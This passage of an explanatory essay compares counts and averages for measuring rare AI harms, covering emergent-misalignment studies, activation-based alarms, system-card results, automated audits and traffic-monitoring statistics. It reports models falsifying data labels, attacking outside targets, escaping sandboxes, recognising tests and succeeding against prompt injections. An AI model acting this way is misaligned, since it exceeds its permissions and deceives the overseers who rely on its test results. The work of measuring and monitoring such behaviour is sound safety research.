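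A language model, usually GPT-4o, rates the answers, and these ratings give an exceedance rate at the usual cut-offs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence. Nadaf notes that the original study's rate was 20 percent on these eight questions but 6 percent on the set of 48.

### Zero on one set of questions

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 bad datasets, then ran the eight standard questions and their own benchmark, EMERGE. For two datasets, insecure code and bad mathematics answers, the misalignment rate on the standard questions, averaged over the eight models, was 0.00. But on EMERGE, the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics data shifted deception by 0.31.

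These shifts may look like changes in an average harm score, but they come from counts too. If $r$ is the misalignment rate for one behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. Before fine-tuning, the models' deception rates averaged 54 percent, so a shift of 0.31 is an increase of roughly 14 percentage points. Their discrimination rates averaged 9 percent, so a shift of 0.18 is roughly 16 points. The smaller shift may therefore be the larger change in the number of bad answers.

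Domingues and colleagues used the same judges and the same cut-off of 30 for both tests, so the zeros reflect the choice of questions. A question about making money gives a model little chance to discriminate, whereas many of EMERGE's items involve choosing between two people or groups. The cut-off could still miss a milder change. If the alignment rating of every answer to the eight questions had fallen from 95 to 60, the misalignment rate would still be zero, even though the average would have dropped by 35 points.

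The standard questions were much better at measuring the overall size of a change than at measuring changes in individual behaviours. When two fine-tuned models had the same misalignment rate on these questions, their average shifts across EMERGE's behaviours typically differed by 0.04, compared with 0.24 when the rates differed. But in 68 percent of the pairs with equal rates, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The rate on the standard questions explained 79 percent of the variation in anti-human sentiment but 28 percent of the variation in deception.

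Ranking datasets by their rates on the standard questions can also give the wrong order. Training on sycophantic answers gave a rate of 0.17 and training on bad financial advice gave 0.18, but the sycophancy data caused more than twice the average shift on EMERGE. The EMERGE average combines rates for different behaviours, so none of these results shows whether an average harm score would have worked better than a count.

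### Harm that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that the rate can depend even more strongly on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format answers as Python strings, which resembles the coding data, the misalignment rate was 25.0 percent for the same mixture and 22.3 percent for a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code.

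In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

None of the 800 answers to the eight standard questions was misaligned, so by the rule of three, the true rate on those questions could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. This limit doesn't apply to questions about fishing. Averaging the same 800 scores would probably have missed the problem too, because the harmful answers appear only with a cue that the standard questions lack.

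Adding good data after the bad data had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the coding tasks.

### An alarm trained on a count

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) indirectly compared a count with an average score in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They built an alarm that measures how far a model's internal activations move during fine-tuning along seven directions that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A statistical model converts these movements into a predicted misalignment rate, and the alarm goes off if the prediction exceeds 6 percent.

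The researchers calibrated the alarm on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saved a version of each model, called a checkpoint, every ten training steps. The measured misalignment rate was above 6 percent in 217 of the 468 test checkpoints, and the alarm missed only four of these. But it gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first went off at the checkpoint where the measured rate crossed 6 percent.

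The measured rates are imprecise because each comes from one answer to each of 72 questions. If the judge can score all 72 answers, a checkpoint exceeds 6 percent only when at least five are misaligned. A model with a true rate of 10 percent would give four or fewer misaligned answers about 14 percent of the time.

Nghiem and colleagues also gave every checkpoint a Safety Score, which is the average grade GPT-4o-mini gave its answers to 140 other prompts. The possible grades were 0, 0.5 and 1, with higher grades for safer answers. The alarm's predicted misalignment rate closely tracked the fall in this score, with an R-squared of 0.83. The researchers reported that the two measures agreed on 96.4 percent of checkpoints when a fall of 0.10 was treated as dangerous.

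The close agreement is unsurprising because harmful answers were common in many of these runs. One model trained on subtle misinformation reached a misalignment rate of 29 percent, a change large enough to move both the count and the average. The Safety Score can fall by 0.10 only if at least a tenth of the answers get worse, and one newly harmful answer in 1,000 would lower it by at most 0.001. The experiment therefore does not show which measure would detect rare harm first.

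The alarm missed ten checkpoints whose Safety Score had fallen by at least 0.10. Nine of them came from Qwen 2.5 7B, making up 21 percent of the Qwen checkpoints with such a fall. Across all models, the alarm missed only four checkpoints with a measured misalignment rate above 6 percent, so at least five of the nine Qwen checkpoints had a measured rate of 6 percent or less.

A broad but mild decline could explain this, since many answers could drop from 1 to 0.5 without any becoming bad enough to count as misaligned. I think this is the study's most interesting hint that an average can detect something a count misses. It is only a hint, because the Safety Score came from different prompts and a different judge, and a few more or fewer misaligned answers among 72 could also explain the disagreement.

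### One harmful answer in 10,000

In most emergent-misalignment experiments, every training example is bad. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) tested a more realistic case by fine-tuning a small Llama model on medical advice, only 5 percent of which was bad. When the model was then asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, about one response in 10,000 was harmful.

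They then amplified the effect of the fine-tuning by exaggerating the difference between the model's next-word predictions before and after training. With amplification, about one response in 30 was harmful. An evaluator would need about 30,000 ordinary responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful one, but only about 90 amplified responses. Across the mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times as common.

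Amplification can also reveal a change early in training. In another experiment, Goodfire asked a model to say something harmful. Five percent of the way through a training run, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, while the amplified version complied in one of 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied in one of 100.

The rate measured with amplification differs from the model's real rate, and Goodfire recommends the method for finding bad behaviour rather than for measuring how common it is. Importance sampling could in principle estimate the real rate by sampling responses from the amplified model and reweighting them.

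The judge's errors are a problem even for the ordinary rate of one in 10,000, since one false positive per 10,000 harmless responses would produce it. Goodfire printed six randomly chosen amplified answers that the judge had labelled harmful. One begins a violent suggestion involving a gun, but another only recommends building a friendship with the husband and growing together. Some of the answers counted as harmful in the ordinary rate may therefore be mislabelled.

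### Disputes over what to count

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that the standard scoring counts answers that are not emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on benign datasets, and the standard scoring still found misaligned answers. They read those answers and found other explanations for many of them. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story. Another, trained on customer-service conversations, wrongly said, probably out of ignorance, that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet.

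Hao and Andrews want to count only answers that show a general shift towards a misaligned character. They gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to ignore answers that merely carried over that data's topic or style, which lowered the rates.

A researcher on the original study named Jan, evidently Jan Betley, replied that the original judge's instructions had been tuned and manually checked for GPT-4o. They include a separate label for unrelated code, because models trained on code sometimes produce it for no reason. Jan also argued that how much these errors matter depends on the claim. To show that emergent misalignment exists, a few clear examples are enough, and reporting 15 percent instead of 5 percent matters less. But a claim that one model is more misaligned than another must rule out the possibility that the difference comes from answers that only carry over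 the training topic. The post's author agreed.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a condition to the standard scoring. To count, an answer must also fall outside the subject of the training data, because a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally give more of it when asked how to make money quickly. Domingues and colleagues instead remove test items that share a subject with the training data.

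Benign training data can also produce misalignment rates similar to those from bad data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on unpopular artistic preferences and another on harmless answers about topics such as manure. On the eight standard questions, 5.9 percent of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5 percent of the second's were misaligned. The paper cites a rate of 4.0 percent from an earlier study that used insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that bad data caused the harm, unless the researchers also test a model trained on comparable benign data.

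For 12 of the 13 datasets in EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.23 with the bad data and −0.02 with the controls, so the bad answers probably caused most of the change, rather than fine-tuning in general. Insecure code is the exception because its control uses mostly different prompts.

Scoring also adds uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers from the model trained on artistic preferences, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on whether a rating of exactly 30 counted. They recommend averaging the judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, before applying the cut-off. Without this averaging, including ratings of exactly 30 raised the rate for one model trained on legal data from 26.9 to 42.0 percent. With it, the rate was 32.7 percent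 either way.

Even a correctly measured change can be attributed to the wrong cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good training examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but differences in the length of the training responses largely explained this. Once the lengths were equalised, training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

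### How rare the harm must be for a count to win

Harm rates in these experiments range from one in 10,000 to more than 30 percent, and whether a count or an average works better depends on the rate. The table shows roughly how many answers an evaluator needs from each of the two models, original and fine-tuned, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The estimates assume that the original model gives no misaligned answers, that ratings of harmless answers have a standard deviation of 10, and that each newly misaligned answer is rated 80 points worse.

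| Share of answers that become misaligned | Change in the average | Answers needed with the average | Answers needed with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original study, eight questions) | 16 points | about 30 | about 30 |
| 6% (original study, 48 questions) | 4.8 points | about 150 | about 110 |
| 0.4% (upper limit after 800 clean answers) | 0.32 points | about 14,000 | about 1,700 |
| 0.01% (Goodfire's diluted data) | 0.008 points | about 19 million | about 67,000 |

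At the rates in the original study, either the count or the average would detect the change with a modest sample, which fits the close agreement Nghiem and colleagues found. For data as diluted as Goodfire's, the count needs about 67,000 answers, which is still a lot but nearly 300 times fewer than the average needs. The calculation assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

A mild decline across all answers would instead favor the average. If every rating fell by 5 points and none crossed the cut-off, about 50 answers from each model would be enough to detect the change using the average, but the count would stay the same however many answers were sampled. In these experiments, only the Qwen checkpoints might show this pattern.

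None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using a count instead of an average. Domingues and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues and Goodfire compare rates with other rates, while Nghiem and colleagues compare a predicted rate with an average from different prompts. A direct test would calculate both measures from the same rated answers, ideally for models trained on diluted data. The standard test already produces those ratings, so researchers would not need to collect new answers.

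## Use in developers' tests and deployed systems

Developers have to choose between counts and averages both when they decide whether to release a model and when they monitor it in use. One of the first widely used tests, RealToxicityPrompts (2020), used two tail metrics. Gehman and colleagues had language models complete many sentence openings, or prompts, 25 times each, and the Perspective service scored every completion for toxicity from 0 to 1. The expected maximum was the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. The toxicity probability was the share of prompts with at least one completion that scored 0.5 or more.

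Sampling 25 completions per prompt is enough only for models that fail often. If each completion has a one in 10,000 chance of being toxic, about 0.25 percent of prompts will produce a toxic completion in 25 samples. Developers now rely more on deliberately difficult prompts, repeated attacks, automated audits and simulations of real use.

### Success within several attempts

Tests of attacks still measure the chance that at least one of several attempts will succeed. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

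Astra's 8.5 percent could mean that attempts succeed 0.6 percent of the time in every scenario, or that they always succeed in 8.5 percent of scenarios and never in the rest. OpenAI plots the results for one, ten and 15 attempts, which helps to distinguish these cases.

Reporting successes instead of failures can make a large improvement look small. In OpenAI's prompt-injection test, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. That is a gain of less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

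### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one language model tries to get another to behave badly, and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic released two open-source tools for this in 2025, Petri and Bloom. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any software tools, and the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on many kinds of behaviour. Evaluators often average these scores. Bloom generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour, and its main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10.

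Suppose an evaluator audits four models with 100 transcripts each.

| Scores | Average | Share scoring at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts score 2 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 90 score 1 and ten score 10 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 90 score 1 and ten score 7 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 90 score 1 and ten score 6 | 1.5 | 0% |

The first model has the worst average, although none of its transcripts is seriously bad. The elicitation rate does not distinguish the second model from the third, and it shows nothing wrong with the fourth. Publishing the number of transcripts at each score would avoid both problems and, with only ten possible scores, would take one short table.

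Combining different behaviours into one overall level also hides how often each occurs. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it summed up the automated assessment as showing a low overall level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Two models could have the same overall level even if one deceived users more often and the other helped with misuse more often.

An average or rate from an audit doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor is looking for it. The result also depends heavily on the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to test whether Astra, stuck on a simulated hacking exercise, would attack outside software projects. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

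Models can also recognise an audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. 43 percent of transcripts reached that threshold, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

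The effect could be modest or very large. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved in those 43 percent of transcripts, but would have misbehaved in them as often as in the others if it hadn't suspected a test. Its true rate would then be 1.75 times the measured one. If the model mainly suspects a test in scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave most often, the true rate could be many times the measured one.

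### Rare behaviour in recent system cards

A system card is the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's system card and one result for Claude Mythos 5.2 from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Neither source gives intervals for these results in its text, so the last column shows Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from the counts.

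| Model and test | What counts as an event | Events | Sample size | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, simulated coding work | Severity 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043–0.088% |
| Astra, research task | Falsified data labels | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10–0.27% |
| Astra, same task with the harm explained | Falsified data labels | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0–0.018% |
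| Astra, hacking exercise with internet use ruled out | Attack on an outside target | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.05–1.4% |
| Astra, hacking tasks with a planted shortcut | Attack on the shortcut | 0 | Not reported | 0% | Cannot be calculated |
| Mythos 5.2, weakened sandbox | Use of credentials or files outside the sandbox | Not reported | More than 1,800 | 3.1% | About 2.4–4.0% |

The first row comes from a simulated deployment. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its employees and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn, while another model simulated the software tools. A monitor then rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

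GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks, so Astra had 53 percent fewer. If we treat the two counts as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 comparisons, but the true reduction could be between about 30 and 70 percent. If 20 of each model's flags were false positives, the true reduction would be 74 percent.

The total also combines changes in different directions. Flags for credential searches became more common with Astra, while several other kinds became rarer. Milder behaviour, at severity 1 or 2, fell by only 30 percent, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks.

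Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned it, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This check can't detect test awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Apollo Research ran the data-labelling test. It needed 10,000 runs because a sample of 100 would have had an 84 percent chance of containing no falsified labels. A small sample was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo cautions that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days.

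The zero result for the planted shortcut is hard to interpret without a sample size. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 percent of cases on this test. If that figure comes from the same runs, there were at least about 400 of them, and by the rule of three the true attack rate is below about 0.75 percent. OpenAI warns that the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

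In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 escaped in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5 in 39 percent. The differences between Mythos 5.2 and the other two Mythos models are far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be. Most tasks could only be solved by escaping, so Mythos 5.2's rate is much higher than one would expect in normal use.

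### What the results decide

OpenAI now requires a model to undergo alignment tests before employees can use it, and then restricts access for an initial period. The alignment section of Astra's card mostly compares the model with its predecessor and doesn't specify what rate would have been too high. OpenAI describes the simulated coding work as an additional signal about internal risk, because outside users do different work.

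Developers can use test results to change a model or judge its risk. After tests showed that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, based on several kinds of evidence, including outside tests and monitoring during training.

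### Why hard prompts do not give real rates

OpenAI repeatedly warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues published error rates on both for several models, which shows how much the rates differ. These are the figures for GPT-5.4.

| Kind of content | Unsafe responses to difficult prompts | Unsafe responses in real use |
|---|---|---|
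| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

For violence, the rate on difficult prompts was about 1,200 times the real rate, but for sexual content it was only about 60 times, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. For extremism, all four models tested from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored 0.0 percent on the difficult prompts, while the real rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

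Among 13 cases where the real rate of a problem changed by at least half, replaying past conversations with a new model correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, compared with seven for difficult prompts. OpenAI now uses such replays in its safety review before release. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, forecasts from the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as in the previous model.

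Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that their automated search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. If the search finds nothing, the upper limit on a new kind's rate must therefore be higher than the rule of three gives. To allow for up to ten new kinds with an overall error of 5 percent, the chance of missing each one must be at most 0.5 percent. That requires an expected count of 20, so the limit is $20/n$ instead of $3/n$, or about 0.003 percent. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

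### Shares of users and shares of messages

Some published rates measure how many users show signs of distress, not how often the model responds to them harmfully. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the second figure corresponds to about 1.2 million people.

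The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per message or per user. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages and 0.07 percent of users in a week, since one such message is enough to count a user.

OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably because such conversations are so rare. For instance, a scorer that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users would add 0.05 percentage points, which is most of the 0.07 percent.

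### Sampling live traffic

A random sample of live traffic contains few harmful items, and labelling everything is too expensive. Dobi and colleagues solve this for Pinterest by sampling risky posts more often and then correcting for the oversampling. They applied the method to users' posts rather than AI outputs, but it would also work for a chatbot's responses.

If post $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it breaks a given policy and 0 if not, the share of views that went to violating posts, or prevalence, is

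$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

Each post already has a risk score $s_j$ from Pinterest's safety models. The chance $p_j$ of drawing a post is proportional to $C_j(s_j+\epsilon)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that even a post with a very low score can be drawn. A language model then labels the $m$ sampled posts according to the written policy. The estimate divides each one by its chance of selection:

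$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^m C_i/p_i}.$$

This is importance sampling applied to posts. The risk score determines only which posts to label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

In this invented example, 100 million posts have one view each, and 0.1 percent of them break a policy. The risk score puts one million posts in a high-risk group, which contains 90,000 of the 100,000 violations. The evaluator can label 20,000 posts and draws 10,000 from the high-risk group and 10,000 from the rest.

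| Group | Posts | Violations | Labels | Expected violations found | Posts that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1 million | 90,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Low risk | 99 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 9,900 |

The expected total is $900\times100+1\times9{,}900$, or about 100,000 violations, which matches the true total. Its relative standard error is about 10 percent, compared with 22 percent for 20,000 posts drawn at random. A random sample would need about 93,000 labels to be as precise.

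The weighted sample contains 45 times as many violations as a random one, but its prevalence estimate is only as precise as one from a random sample 4.6 times its size, so the number of violations found overstates the benefit of this design. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where the evaluator expects to find a single violation. More than a third of samples will contain no violations from that group and will yield a prevalence estimate of about 0.09 percent.

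In production, violations were six to 11 times as common in samples drawn with Dobi and colleagues' weighting as in samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, the weighting narrowed the interval by about 46 percent. Raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

One sample also provides separate estimates for each country or part of the site. Pinterest repeats the sampling every day with 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy, and sends an alert if the weekly average changes by more than a set amount, typically 5 to 6.5 percent. That amount is the smallest change that a test comparing two weeks at the 5 percent significance level would detect 80 percent of the time, or about 2.8 standard errors.

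Using it as the alarm threshold is stricter than it seems. If the estimates vary independently and follow a normal distribution, two weeks with no real change between them will trigger an alarm only 0.5 percent of the time. But a real change of exactly that size will trigger one only half the time, not 80 percent of the time. Dobi and colleagues note that daily estimates can be correlated, so they check the thresholds against past data. After an alert, they label the same posts again and have experts review the ones that affected the estimate most.

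### An alarm for two events a week

Pinterest can measure small changes because it labels so many posts. A developer that confirms only about two serious incidents a week has to work with the counts themselves. If incidents are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.

Suppose the developer investigates any week with six or more incidents. At the normal rate this happens in 1.7 percent of weeks, so a false alarm occurs about once every 60 weeks. If the rate doubles from two to four a week, the chance of an alarm rises to 21.5 percent a week, and the average delay before an alarm is $1/0.215$, or 4.7 weeks. By then the developer will have had about nine more incidents than normal.

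The usual control chart sets its threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at $2+3\sqrt2=6.2$, so the alarm requires seven incidents. False alarms are then much rarer, but a doubling of the incident rate takes twice as long to detect.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does better by combining evidence from several weeks. Each week, the developer adds the number of incidents minus 3 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and investigates if it reaches 5. Starting from zero, consecutive weeks with four, five and five incidents bring the total to 1, 3 and 5, which triggers an investigation even though no single week had six incidents.

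| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more in a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| Six or more in a week | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Seven or more in a week | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| Running total reaches 5 | 188 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

The running total takes half a week longer than the six-incident rule to detect a doubling of the rate, but it raises about a third as many false alarms. The delay in the table is for a total that is at zero when the rate doubles.

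All these rules need adjusting as usage grows. If traffic rises by half and the model stays the same, the expected count becomes three a week, and the six-incident rule gives a false alarm every 12 weeks instead of every 60. Bursts of incidents also cause more alarms than the Poisson distribution predicts. An alarm caused by a burst may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of a lasting change in the rate.

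### Betting tests and shifts in scores

All the rules in the table will eventually give a false alarm. A betting test can instead limit the chance of ever giving one. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it each week by $2^Xe^{-2}$, where $X$ is the number of incidents. This factor is the probability of $X$ incidents at the doubled rate divided by their probability at the normal rate. At the normal rate the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

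If the rate has already doubled at the start, the stake typically reaches 20 in four or five weeks. But the stake tends to shrink in normal weeks, and after a normal year it is so small that a doubling would typically take about 45 more weeks to detect. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero, but it produces occasional false alarms.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) monitors a safety classifier's scores instead of confirmed incidents, so it needs no human labels. The main detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from normal use. It computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the two sets' shares of scores at or below the threshold. The alarm goes off when this statistic exceeds a level set by simulating unchanged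 traffic.

In 86.8 percent of 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on matching unchanged traffic. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs. On unchanged traffic, it gave a false alarm in 2.0 to 9.5 percent of test streams, depending on the classifier, compared with 0 to 1 percent for a test based on betting. The main detector's false alarms were 5.4 times as common on more varied, realistic traffic, unless Leong recalibrated it on that traffic.

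Leong points out that the results measure detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The changes in this experiment were also large, since most of them replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. The same detector would almost certainly miss a change in rare harm. If 1 percent of scores move from the bottom of the scale to the top, the expected share of scores above any threshold changes by at most 0.01. When two sets of 100 scores are compared and nothing has changed, these shares still differ by chance by about 0.19 or more at some threshold in one comparison in 20.
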